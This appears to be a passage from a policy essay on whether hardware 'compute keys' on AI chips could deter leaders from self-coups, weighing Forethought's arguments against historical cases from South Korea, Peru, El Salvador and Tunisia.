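Leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. Forethought thinks the most plausible plotters start out wanting much less than full power, and past self-coups give this some support. Castillo and Serrano each acted in a crisis with congress, and neither could have foreseen his particular crisis when he took office, so either might have accepted compute keys early in his term. Yoon's drone flights suggest that he was planning about two months ahead, which is long enough to prepare arrests but not to replace a country's chips. The argument is weaker for a leader like Bukele,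 who had more than a year between his failed threat and his takeover of the court.

The long development time also makes it easier for a leader to sign the scheme into law. The current US president's term ends in January 2029, before a scheme on Ansari's timetable would be ready, so he would be restraining his successors more than himself. But any successor who took office before the scheme started working could cancel it, and the one in office just before the start date would have the strongest motive.

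Forethought also argues that removing safeguards has downsides, and that no one acting alone can remove certain ones, such as government oversight. That may be true in law, but Fujimori and Saied dismissed their overseers by decree. Wired keys would be harder to remove, because that would mean replacing hardware, which costs money and gives other people time to notice.

A president could still weaken the scheme without abolishing it, by adding a new exemption each year or refusing to fund the keyholders' equipment. Forethought expects safeguards to last longer if governments implement them efficiently and argue for them convincingly. So a scheme that accidentally stopped a hospital's computers in its first year might not survive the next election, even under a president with no interest in a self-coup.

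The last reply is that leaders don't know who will hold power later. Forethought borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a "veil of ignorance", under which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Real politicians know their present positions, but not the results of future elections. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will take over Congress in January 2027, while a Republican remains president. Neither party can know who will be in the White House when the first locked chips arrive.

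Constitutional history suggests that such uncertainty can produce real restraints. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg argued in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) that parties unsure of winning future elections create strong constitutional courts as insurance against losing. In South Korea, one of his main cases, politicians agreed on a constitutional court in 1987, when several leaders had a realistic chance of winning the presidency. That court removed Yoon from office in 2025.

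So far, though, American legislators have agreed more readily on restraining China than on restraining their own executive. The committee voted unanimously for tracking exported chips, whereas the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer and would strengthen the executive branch. A failed self-coup might make legislators more willing to restrain the executive. In South Korea, for example, the assembly protected its right to meet only after soldiers had broken into its building.

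Tunisia's politicians faced the same uncertainty, yet they never filled the constitutional court that their 2014 constitution created. Parties negotiating over compute keys could likewise agree on the chips and the threshold but not on who should hold the keys. Under default-off, the clusters would not start until enough keys were assigned to meet the threshold. That would press the parties to choose holders, but it would also give them a reason to switch to default-on or drop the scheme.
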